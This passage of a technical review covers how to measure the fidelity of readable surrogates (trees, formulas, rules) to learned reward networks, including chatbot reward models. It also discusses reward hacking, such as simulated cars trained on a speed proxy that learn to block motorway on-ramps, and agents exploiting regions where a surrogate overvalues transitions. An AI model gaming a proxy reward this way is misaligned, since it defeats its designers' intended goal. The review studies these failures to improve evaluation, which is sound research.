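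In PointMaze, the state and action distributions that EPIC uses to remove shaping also came from the coverage distribution, so changing the coverage changed the canonical rewards too. Keeping those two distributions fixed and changing only the transitions used for the correlation would isolate the effect of coverage, but it would lose the guarantees that depend on all the distributions matching.

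### Correlations that break down during training

A surrogate may match the network on every kind of behaviour seen so far but stop matching it once an agent optimises the surrogate. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study this problem for proxy rewards, which they define as rewards that correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy. They call it reward hacking when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

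One of the paper's five environments is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward penalises commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under normal human driving. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet training on the proxy alone led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

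Their main theorem limits the damage. Define a policy's gain under a reward as the increase in its average discounted reward over the base policy's, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The χ² term measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy visits each state-action pair by how often the base policy does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. The theorem requires that the base policy sometimes visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

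None of the experiments involved a tree fitted to a network, but the theorem holds for any two reward functions. It therefore applies with the network as the true reward, the surrogate as the proxy, and the policy that supplied the coverage as the base policy.

Suppose the base policy in the three-state example enters A once in a thousand steps and otherwise enters B and C equally often. The correlation between Tree 3 and the unshaped N is then 0.992. These rewards depend only on the state entered, so χ² can be computed from how often each policy enters each state. An agent trained on Tree 3 always enters A, 1,000 times as often as the base policy, so χ² is 999. The gain predicted from the tree is 2.99 standard deviations, but the square-root term is 3.98. The theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 1.00 standard deviation under N, and the agent's actual loss is almost exactly that.

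Laidlaw and colleagues use the theorem to design a penalty that keeps the agent close to the base policy during training. In the traffic simulator, one version raised the true reward to −1,150. This is about twice as good as the base policy and not far short of the −930 achieved by training on the true reward.

The penalty works best when it covers the states an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step still led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Such a penalty could keep an agent trained on a surrogate near the transitions used to score the surrogate.

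### Collecting transitions where the surrogate leads

Another approach is to extend the coverage to wherever the surrogate takes the agent. Researchers who copy policies into small models already do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. When a copied policy's mistakes take it to states the original never visited, it has no examples to follow. DAgger adds them:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit the copy to them.
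2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the original policy what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, refit the copy, and go back to step 2.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses DAgger to fit a decision tree to an agent's policy, then gives a language model the relevant path through the tree so the model can explain an action.

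*ORCAID*, a 2026 method for fitting rules to policies, groups the visited states into clusters and samples around the cluster centres with a little noise. This stops frequently visited regions, such as the area around the start state, from dominating the fit. The paper rejects sampling the whole state space at random because it scales poorly with the number of state variables.

In each DAgger round, *ORCAID* keeps only the states where the copy's action differs significantly from the original's. This makes sense for fitting, but a test set of such states would over-represent disagreement, so fidelity should be measured on fresh transitions not selected this way.

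*ReShap*, another 2026 study, runs the original policy for 1,000 episodes and fits its copies only to the states that policy visits, rather than using DAgger. In one lunar-lander test, a decision tree chose the same action as the original in 78% of states but achieved only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression matched the original's action in 73% of states but achieved 198.4% of its return. The original agent was weak, which makes beating it less impressive. Still, the result shows that agreement with the original policy can be a poor predictor of how well a copy performs when it is in control.

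A reward surrogate takes no actions, so in step 2 one instead trains an agent on it, or has a planner optimise it, and records the transitions visited. Relabelling is easy because it only requires scoring these transitions with the network. Each round takes much more computation than a round of ordinary DAgger, but optimisation steers the agent towards transitions the surrogate overvalues, which exposes the errors that matter most for regret.

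Suppose an engineer has removed N's shaping and fits a tree to transitions that enter only B or C. The network gives 1 for entering C and 0 for entering B. Splitting on "is the next state C?" fits these data perfectly, but so does splitting on "is the next state anything other than B?" If the algorithm picks the second split, the tree also gives 1 for entering A, and an agent trained on it may go to A and stay there. The network gives those transitions 0. Once the engineer adds them to the data, only the first split still fits perfectly, and the regret falls from as much as 10 to 0.

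This may take many rounds. A tree with a limited number of leaves can't match the network everywhere, so fixing the region that one agent exploited may create an error elsewhere for the next agent to exploit. An agent therefore needs to be trained on the final tree, because the earlier agents optimised different trees. *ORCAID* and the work by Zhang and colleagues both copy policies, so they don't show how many rounds a reward tree would need.

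### Matching coverage to purpose

These are reasonable choices for four common purposes:

| Purpose | Transitions to measure over |
|---|---|
| Describing what the network learned from people | Held-out transitions from the clips that people compared |
| Explaining an agent's past behaviour | The states it visited, with every available action scored in each |
| Auditing a reward before deployment | Random, mixed and varied-skill behaviour, plus agents trained on the network and on the surrogate, in each environment where the system may be used |
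| Replacing the network with the surrogate in training | Fresh transitions from agents trained on the latest surrogate, plus agents trained on the network |

There is a good argument that no fixed distribution is enough. Skalse and colleagues point out that a test set can only establish accuracy on the distribution it came from, while optimising a reward necessarily changes the distribution. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) formalise this problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They look for the reward function that would be worst for the agent among all those with a given correlation with a proxy under a reference policy. The correlation does not constrain the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

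Liu and colleagues have to plan for that worst case because the true reward is hidden from them. An engineer comparing a tree with a network can instead use the network to score any transition, but it is hard to know which transitions to try.

It therefore helps to report a separate score for each distribution and highlight the worst, rather than pooling the transitions into one average. Pooling can hide the problem again, because a region that dominates one distribution may be a small fraction of the pooled transitions. In PointMaze, the worst EPIC distance over the random, expert and mixed distributions was 0.036 for the regression network, 0.100 for the preference network and 0.397 for Mirage, which correctly separates Mirage from the two good rewards. However, the state-only AIRL reward had a larger worst distance, 0.572, even though agents trained on it did slightly better than those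 trained on Mirage.

The worst score also depends on which distributions are included. Without the mixture, Mirage's worst distance would have been 0.017 and it would have ranked first. An agent trained on Mirage should learn to visit the mirage state, so its transitions would probably have exposed the problem too. Transitions from agents trained on the surrogate are therefore the most important addition to the list when regret is the concern.

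## Reward models that score language-model answers

Developers also use reward networks to train the language models behind chatbots. Such a network, usually called a reward model, takes a prompt x and a complete answer y and outputs one number, r(x, y). The answer counts as a single action that ends the episode, so there are no rewards to sum over time. A surrogate's score then depends mostly on whether the evaluator compares answers to the same prompt or to different prompts.

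### Which changes are harmless

Because a terminal state has zero potential, all that remains of shaping in a one-step episode is −Φ(x), which can be any number for each prompt. Two reward models therefore rank the answers to every prompt identically if

r′(x, y) = λr(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive λ and some function b of the prompt alone. The language model chooses the answer but not the prompt, so b(x) changes every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount. (In a conversation of several turns, an answer can influence the next prompt. The model could then collect a larger b by steering the user, and the multi-step definition applies again.)

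The usual training data don't determine b(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, because people compare two answers to the same prompt and b(x) cancels. A reward model may therefore score every answer to a maths question near 2 and every poem near −5, but this difference doesn't mean that the poems are worse.

Many developers also penalise the language model for drifting away from the model it started as, π₀. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

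π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Scaling the scores does change the probabilities, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A surrogate's scale therefore matters to someone who trains on it with a fixed β, though not to someone who only reads it.

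### Comparing answers to the same prompt

An evaluator should collect several answers to each prompt and calculate ranking agreement only over pairs that share a prompt. Before calculating a correlation, the evaluator should *centre* the scores by subtracting the average score of the answers to the same prompt. Centring removes the prompt-only term b(x) and preserves the gap between the scores of any two answers to a prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operation in a theory of reward learning. EPIC's canonicalisation serves the same purpose in multi-step tasks, where it subtracts the average reward for leaving a state.

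The numbers in this example are invented. Four prompts have two answers each, and each cell gives the scores of the first and second answers. The formula depends mainly on the prompt's topic. The tree has one split and gives 1 if the answer includes a reason and 0 otherwise.

| | Network | Formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Prompt 3 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 0, 1 |
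| Prompt 4 | 10, 11 | 11, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Correlation with the network, raw scores | | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Correlation with the network, centred scores | | 0 | 1 |
| Pairs in the network's order, all answers | | 26 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Pairs in the network's order, same prompt | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Within a prompt, the formula does no better than chance, even though it looks excellent on the pooled scores and the tree looks useless. Using the formula to choose an answer to each prompt would give an average network score of 6, the same as choosing at random, while using the tree would give 6.5, the highest possible.

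Differences between prompts account for 98% of the variance in the network's scores. An ordinary regression tree fitted to the raw scores would therefore split first on the prompt's topic, just as the trees in the three-state example used their first splits on shaping. Fitting the tree to centred scores avoids this.

Centred correlation gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary widely, whereas averaging the share of correctly ordered pairs over prompts counts every prompt equally. If the two measures disagree, the likely cause is a few prompts with widely spread scores.

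### Pointwise and pairwise errors

Let e be the surrogate's score minus the network's. The pointwise error is the average of e², and the pairwise error is the average of (e₁ − e₂)² for two answers to the same prompt. If the two answers are independent draws,

E[(e₁ − e₂)²] = 2 × Var(e)

where Var(e) is the variance of e among answers to one prompt. The pairwise error is therefore twice the mean squared error of the centred scores, and nobody has to go through all the pairs to compute it. In the invented example, the formula has an R² of 0.96 on raw scores and −1 on centred ones. The tree has −2.6 and 1.

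Lee and colleagues study which error to minimise when fitting a reward. They assume the true reward is a learnable function of the prompt and answer plus an arbitrary b(x). They show that a small centred error limits regret, provided the data cover the relevant answers. If the learner chooses from a finite set of functions, only the guarantee for pointwise fitting includes a penalty for failing to represent b(x). They also construct a case in which, given enough prompts, pairwise fitting almost certainly reaches zero regret but pointwise fitting doesn't.

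For linear functions, neither pointwise nor pairwise fitting is always better. In a simulation without any b(x), pointwise fitting had lower regret when the data rarely included two answers of different value to the same prompt, because pairwise fitting then has little information to use. As b(x) grew, pairwise fitting came to have the lower regret.

Lee and colleagues ran a test close to what a surrogate's evaluator does, comparing simple models with real reward networks rather than with human labels. They collected 1,000 prompts, generated 1,000 answers to each, and scored them with three public reward models. They fitted linear scorers to these scores on 800 of the prompts and measured regret on the other 200. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, pairwise fitting had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.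 However, the scorers used 3,072 numbers from inside a language model as features, so a person could not read the scorers.

The case for using pairwise error is stronger when measuring fidelity than when fitting the tree or formula. Pointwise fitting can work better because informative pairs are scarce, but an evaluator can get more pairs by generating more answers and scoring them with the network. Pointwise error is still the right measure when the raw score matters, such as when a fixed threshold is used to reject answers.

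### Matching labels, choices and reasons

Published agreement figures for readable rules often measure agreement with something other than a learned reward function. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts rules from human or AI preference data. A reasoning model explains why one answer in a pair is better, turns its explanation into rules, and merges duplicates. A second language model then judges whether an answer satisfies each rule, and the reward is the share of rules satisfied. During training, Wang and Xiong add this reward to the one from an ordinary reward model.

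Individual rules reportedly agree well with preferences on 1,024 test examples from the UltraFeedback dataset and on a set of human judgements. The preferences are the datasets' labels, so this measures how well a rule predicts the labels and does not measure fidelity to a reward model. Replacing the labels with a reward model's preferences would make this a fidelity test.

The calculation also leaves out pairs in which a rule gives both answers the same verdict. A rule that separates only one pair in twenty could therefore have 90% agreement without ranking the answers in the other nineteen. A fidelity score of this kind should be reported with the share of pairs the rule separates.

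Rules that need a language model to apply them have another source of error, because the model's verdict can change from run to run. When Wang and Xiong repeated each judgement 100 times, the more common verdict made up about 83% of the repeats on average. If every judgement were equally consistent, two runs would agree only about 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement between such a surrogate and a network would come from this variation.

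Even high agreement with the right target doesn't show that a surrogate captures the reasons for the target's outputs. The clearest recent evidence concerns language models' own decisions rather than reward models. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes rated low, medium or high. They fitted a linear model to the choices and tested it on new problems.

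The linear model predicted 80.4% of the choices. But the attribute that contributed most to its prediction matched the one the language model named as most important only 61.0% of the time. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead.

A mismatch could mean that the linear model is wrong or that the language model misreports its reasons. Freedman and Toni tested this by deleting attributes in 314 cases of disagreement. Deleting the linear model's top attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the language model had named. The linear model was therefore the better guide on average, though deleting its top attribute left the choice unchanged in about two in five cases.

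### Editing answers and rescoring them

The same kind of test works on reward models. Suppose a network gives longer answers higher scores, and longer answers in the data usually contain lists. A tree might split on whether the answer has a list and agree with the network on most pairs. Adding a list while keeping the length fixed would reveal the mistake, because the tree's score would rise and the network's wouldn't. Both versions answer the same prompt, so b(x) cancels when their scores are subtracted.

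*RewardExplainer*, the system by He and colleagues, bases its explanations on such edits. A small language model, the explainer, takes as input a prompt, two answers, and which answer the target reward model scored higher. It then describes behaviours that might explain the difference, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

The researchers first trained the explainer on 4,825 examples with descriptions written by GPT-4o. They then had it propose several descriptions for each of 4,000 further pairs of answers and tested each description with two edits. An editing model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Finally, they trained the explainer to prefer descriptions that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

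For one prompt asking why cattle can fly, the weaker answer's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03 when it opened with a plain statement that cattle can't fly. The stronger answer already included that statement, and moving it to the end lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

The evaluation used 300 new answer pairs with three descriptions each. Besides the edits, He and colleagues measured *preference prediction accuracy*. For this, a language-model judge was given one description and both answers in random order, and predicted which answer would score higher if only the described behaviour counted. The table gives the range of results over three target reward models and, for RewardExplainer, three sizes or families of explainer.

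| Method | Preference prediction | Adding raises score | Removing lowers score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 72–74% | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 75–79% | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback from edits | 61–80% | 37–50% | 33–50% | 25–40% |
| RewardExplainer after feedback from edits | 82–92% | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

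Even the best explainers passed both edit tests less than half the time, although they predicted preferences with 82% to 92% accuracy. The prediction test is easier because the explainer is told which answer won. It can cite any real difference that favors that answer, which lets the judge pick the winner whether or not the difference affects the reward model's score.

The edit tests also count a change of any size in the right direction as a success, so they don't distinguish a main reason from a trivial one. Another weakness is that an edit may change more than the intended behaviour. He et al. checked 50 pairs with two language-model judges, which gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only that behaviour. Having the editor first locate the relevant phrases helped most with removals, raising one judge's average from 7.97 to 9.32.

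A tree or formula allows a stricter test because it predicts the size of each change in score as well as its direction. If an edit moves an answer from a leaf worth 0.5 to one worth 2, the network's score should rise by about 1.5, provided the tree and network use the same scale. An evaluator can make such edits for every split and find the splits where the network's score doesn't change.

### Does pairwise accuracy predict the trained model?

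Even if a surrogate orders 95% of pairs as the network does, a language model trained on the surrogate may turn out differently from one trained on the network. Work on reward models gives reasons to suspect this, although most of it compares reward models with human labels or with a stronger reward model.

How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how developers use its scores. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was helpful but not enough on its own for choosing a reward model. Results could fall sharply if the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, even when the reward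 model scored well on the benchmark.

In later work on reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy was mostly a poor guide to how much training with it improved a language model. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so they measured both accuracy and improvement against another network. The correlation between the two was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a better trained model. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to encourage longer answers, while one with 72 billion parameters kept lengths stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much closer relationship for its own benchmark than for others, so the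 choice of test pairs affects how well accuracy predicts improvement.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, but a language model trained with the first kept improving, while the same model trained with the second got much worse. The second reward model more often chose the right answer for a wrong reason, such as preferring a reply to an upset user for its bullet points instead of its empathy. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first.

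Lai and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in choosing between answers had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the language model trained on it. Counting a choice as correct only if the reasons also matched a reference raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. They tested only a handful of reward models, including some they had trained to give better reasons, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a surrogate tree or formula could fail in the same way, because a wrong reason that happens to pick the right answer in ordinary pairs can fail badly once a language model is trained to exploit it.

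### Ties, spread and harmless errors

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks every pair correctly. They demonstrated this by compressing the differences in the true reward without changing how it ranked the answers. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy but improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did.

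Across the six reward models in that experiment, the variance of scores within a prompt correlated at 0.83 with improvement in the true reward after one pass through the data. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with improvement, partly because the set included the compressed reward.

A small tree's scores are especially likely to have low variance. If each leaf predicts the mean of the network's centred scores, the variance of the tree's scores on the fitting data is R² times the network's. A tree with an R² of 0.4 therefore keeps at most 40% of the variance within prompts. Rescaling can restore the average variance, but it can't separate answers that fall in the same leaf. If a two-leaf tree puts a tenth of a language model's answers in the higher leaf, all the answers would get the same score in 43% of groups of eight. Those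 groups would provide no learning signal for training methods such as GRPO, which compare each answer with its group's average.

A tree can also hide a network's preference by giving the same score to answers that the network scores differently. RewardBench 2 includes prompts with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Models do better on these prompts if their scores vary less among the correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones. A tree would probably give all seven colours the same score. If the network scores red slightly higher, a language model trained on the network's scores may learn to always answer red, which a reader of the tree would not expect.

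Shang and colleagues show that a ranking error usually does no harm to training if the overrated answer still scores below the language model's current average, or if the language model almost never gives that answer. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the language model started out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training concentrated on that answer and stalled. When the mediocre answer's reward was changed to −1, the model learned to give the best answer without stalling.

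A surrogate with that last error would still be unfaithful, because an engineer reading it wouldn't learn that training on the network could get stuck.

Measured accuracy also depends on which answers are scored. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. The one with the highest accuracy on answers from an existing dataset (76%) had the lowest accuracy on answers from the language model they were about to train (59%). A surrogate's agreement with a network could differ just as much between the two sources, so the evaluator should sample answers from the language model that will use the reward.

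Best-of-N sampling can then test, with little compute, what happens under optimisation. The evaluator takes the answer that the surrogate scores highest among N answers and subtracts the network's score for it from the network's highest score in the group. Repeating this with N at 4, 16, 64 and 256 shows whether the shortfall grows with N. If it does, the surrogate is overrating rare answers that a few ordinary pairs per prompt would seldom include.

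## Checking the score and reporting it

Anyone who reports an R² or an EPIC distance has already decided what to compare, which transitions to use and which differences to ignore. These decisions can reverse the verdict, so the report should state them, and the evaluator should make them before seeing any scores. A sensible order is:

1. Write down what the surrogate is for and which changes to the reward are harmless. Shaping is harmless if people only want to know which policies are optimal, but not if a monitor compares the raw reward with a threshold. A constant shift matters if episodes can end early. This step comes first because it determines which scores are relevant.
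2. Choose the exact tree or formula that people will read, and score that version.
3. Set aside whole trajectories before fitting, so that the test data are really new.
4. Compute several scores on the held-out data, over every coverage distribution that the purpose requires. The scores have different blind spots, so a disagreement between them helps to locate a problem.
5. Resample the trajectories to get an interval for each score. Otherwise readers can't tell whether one surrogate is better than another or just had a lucky sample.
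6. Compute the same scores for a constant, a linear formula and a second network, because none of the scores has a natural pass mark.
7. Train agents on both rewards and compare what they do. This is the most expensive check and the hardest to interpret, so it comes last.

### Soft and hard trees

A soft tree's average over all its leaves, weighted by probability (the soft output), can differ from the value of its most probable leaf (the hard output), which is what people read. If an input has a 55% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 45% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the soft output is 0.55 and the hard output is 1.

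Kalra and Brown measured both on a ten-by-ten grid where each square shows a handwritten digit and the digit is the reward. They tested their trees on 25,000 held-out pairs of trajectories. With the better of their two leaf designs, the soft output picked the preferred trajectory in 90.8% of pairs and the hard output in 81.8%, compared with 92.4% for a neural network. The soft output was almost as accurate as the network, but the hard output, which is the version a person can follow, made about twice as many mistakes as the soft one. Agents trained on the soft and hard outputs earned 97.3% and 92.9% of the best possible return.

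The soft output isn't always better for training. In the Atari game Breakout, agents trained on the soft output averaged 20.2 points, while those trained on the hard output averaged 50.0. When Kalra and Brown added a penalty that made the tree use its branches more evenly, the averages were 83.5 with the soft output and 51.5 with the hard one. Scores varied greatly between runs, so neither difference is reliable.

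Kalra and Brown trained these trees on preferences, so the accuracies don't measure fidelity to a network. But the gap between soft and hard outputs comes from the tree itself, so a soft tree fitted to a network could have the same gap. Pruning a tree after scoring it, or rounding a formula's constants for printing, could also make the score inaccurate.

### Holding out and resampling trajectories

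Neighbouring steps of a trajectory are often nearly identical. If an evaluator splits the data at random by transition, most test transitions have a close neighbour in the fitting data, and a large tree scores well by memorising those neighbours. Splitting by trajectory avoids this. For chatbot reward models, the evaluator should hold out whole prompts.

Intervals need the same care. Suppose the surrogate's errors on any two steps of the same trajectory have a correlation of 0.5. Then 200 trajectories of 20 steps contain 4,000 transitions, but they determine the average error only as precisely as

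4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 381

independent transitions would. An interval that treated all 4,000 as independent would be less than a third as wide as it should be.

The standard remedy is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 200 trajectories at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After doing this thousands of times, the evaluator reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Gleave and colleagues resampled whole episodes this way for ERC. For EPIC, they calculated the distance 30 times from fresh samples and bootstrapped the 30 results. To compare two surrogates, it's best to score both on the same resampled trajectories and report an interval for the difference, because both tend to score worse on a hard batch.

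### Reference points

A constant surrogate has an R² of zero on the fitting data and an undefined EPIC distance. It gives trajectories of equal length the same return, so it ties every pair. If lengths differ, a positive constant ranks longer trajectories higher, which may agree well with the ranking from a network that rewards staying alive. A tree should match the network's ranking better than this constant does before anyone concludes that the tree captures the task.

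Always guessing the same answer can also score well on yes-or-no questions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of networks trained to fill in missing labels in tables. In ten of their 49 datasets, always guessing the most common label was right more than 70% of the time, and in one, 93% of the time. They point out that 85% agreement with the network means much less on such a dataset than on one with ten equally common labels.

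A linear surrogate shows whether the tree's branches add anything. In the three-state example, with A, B and C numbered 0, 1 and 2 as before, the best linear fit to N for a move from x to x′ is

9.5x′ − 10x − 1/6

Its R² is 0.9996, higher than Tree 2's 0.995. Removing the shaping leaves 0.5x′ plus a constant, so the formula favours C, as N does. It has no regret, and its EPIC distance from N is 0.26. An R² of 0.995 is much less impressive once the reader knows that a formula with three constants does better. (The formula does so well partly because C happens to have the highest number.)

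The third reference point is the distance between two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If a tree is 0.05 from its network and a second network is 0.12 from that same network, the tree is already closer than the second network. Adding leaves to reduce the 0.05 would mostly make the tree copy accidents of one training run. If the tree is 0.30 away, it is probably missing something that both networks learned.

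Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten chatbot reward models under identical conditions and measured how much their scores varied. This table gives the average variance across the ten models, on a scale from 1 to 20, for two of the four test sets:

| Test set | Score of the better answer | Gap between the better and worse answers |
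|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The expected squared difference between two such models is twice the variance. For the score gap between two answers, this is 4.74 on Chat and 0.18 on Reasoning. A surrogate with a mean squared error of 1 on these gaps would be well within seed noise on Chat, but at more than five times the seed noise on Reasoning. On raw scores, the seed noise for Reasoning would be 9.42, and almost any surrogate would look adequate. The evaluator therefore also has to remove harmless offsets when comparing the networks with each other.

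Seed noise also depends on coverage. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models trained with different seeds diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if the seeds had also differed in pretraining, the earlier stage in which the underlying model learns language. The reward models disagreed more as a language model was trained on one of them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five seeds and tested them on RewardBench 2. Overall scores varied by only about 0.011, but scores on prompts with several equally good answers varied by 0.072. The variation on those prompts fell to 0.008 when all five runs used the same seed. The distance between networks should therefore be measured on the same transitions or answers as the surrogate's score.

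An error smaller than the variation between training seeds is unimportant for describing what networks generally learn from the data. It can still matter for auditing one particular network, because an agent trained on that network's rewards can exploit quirks specific to it.

A high score can mislead without this reference point. One rule that Biloš and colleagues tested gives each labelled row a vote, weighted by the attention the row receives from a network called TabPFNv2. The rule chose the same label as TabPFNv2 87.4% of the time. But a different network, TabICLv2, agreed with TabPFNv2 93.4% of the time, although the two networks turn their internal representations into predictions in different ways.

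### Whether a fixed threshold is defensible

Biloš and colleagues set four conditions for calling a rule a faithful surrogate:

- Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's.
- Cohen's κ between their chosen labels is at least 0.8.
- It still matches after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

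κ corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a network and its surrogate each flag 10% of transitions and agree on 90% of all transitions. If their flags were independent, they would still agree on 82%, so Cohen's κ is only 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44.

The researchers call their cut-offs conventional. To test how much the results depend on them, they varied the correlation threshold between 0.80 and 0.90 and the accuracy gap between 1 and 5 points, but they didn't vary the thresholds for κ or the intervention. The voting rule for TabPFNv2 passed on 40 of 49 datasets with the original cut-offs and on 32 to 43 with the others. The rule for TabICLv2 passed on 43, with a range of 38 to 46. The best rule for each network stayed the same.

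The way they combined datasets mattered more. They define the accuracy condition as an average over all 49 datasets, and on that average the voting rule trails TabPFNv2 by 5.0 points, above the limit of 3. They still present the rule as faithful, mainly because of its results on the datasets with few classes, yet they say a similar rule for a third network falls short with a smaller gap of 4.5 points.

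A fixed threshold is defensible for screening candidates if the evaluator sets it in advance and shows the results at stricter and looser values, but it's hard to defend as proof that a reward surrogate is faithful. With a minimum raw correlation of 0.85, Tree 2 would pass at 0.998 and Tree 1 would fail at 0.61. The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC don't supply a usable number either. The intervention condition seems the most worth borrowing, and an evaluator could apply it to a reward model by, for example, editing answers and rescoring them.

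Requiring exact equality would avoid the need for a threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, contrasts surrogates that match on samples with surrogates that provably match on every input. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a collection of trees into one tree with identical outputs. But even checking whether a given tree matches a collection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For rewards, identical outputs are also more than most readers need. Tree 1, for example, would fail that test even though it is equivalent to N.

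### Estimation error and computing cost

Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons between hand-written rewards for PointMass, the task of moving along a line to the origin:

| Method | Time | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8 hours 16 minutes | 0.316 |
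| Training agents, three seeds per reward | 4 hours 6 minutes | not given |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 31 hours for the NPEC results. By either figure, the 17-second version of EPIC is far faster than NPEC. Its interval is also more than ten times narrower. This version is precise enough to tell a distance of 0.1 from one of 0.2, so an evaluator can use it to discard poor candidates and save the slower version of EPIC for the best ones.

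The slow version of EPIC evaluates each reward function about a billion times per comparison, which could take a lot of compute for a large network. The network's canonical rewards don't depend on the surrogate, so the evaluator can store them and then score any number of trees on the same samples by evaluating only the trees.

A narrow interval doesn't rule out a systematic error. ERC's intervals were narrow even though its estimated distance between two equivalent PointMass rewards was 0.56 instead of 0. STARC can have a systematic error too, if its value functions are inaccurate. On Reacher, the simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues got a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, which should also have been 0. They got 1.71 between the true reward and its negative, which should have been 2.

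They suggest that the calculation sums absolute values, so noise in either direction increases the distance between equivalent rewards. A rough estimate supports this. If independent noise makes up 40% of the variance of both canonical rewards, two equivalent rewards have a correlation of 0.6 and a STARC distance of √(2 × 0.4) = 0.89. The same noise would reduce the distance between opposite rewards from 2 to 1.79.

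Anyone can run this check on a reward network by shaping its rewards with a known potential, estimating the distance between the original and the shaped copy, and reporting the result as the estimator's error floor. If the floor is 0.90, a tree that scores 0.95 could be almost perfect, so the score is useful only for ranking.

### From the surrogate to the target

A reader may also want to know how far the surrogate is from the reward that the designers intended. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so two distances can put limits on the third. In PointMaze, the preference network was 0.057 from the true reward under mixed coverage. If a tree were 0.10 from that network, its distance from the true reward would be at most

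0.10 + 0.057 = 0.157

and at least 0.10 − 0.057 = 0.043. The upper limit guarantees a correlation of at least 0.95 between the canonical rewards. All the distances must use the same coverage, state and action distributions. Outside benchmarks nobody has the true reward, but Gleave and colleagues suggest paying once for a good approximation, learned from a large set of human judgements, and adding its estimated error to the sum.

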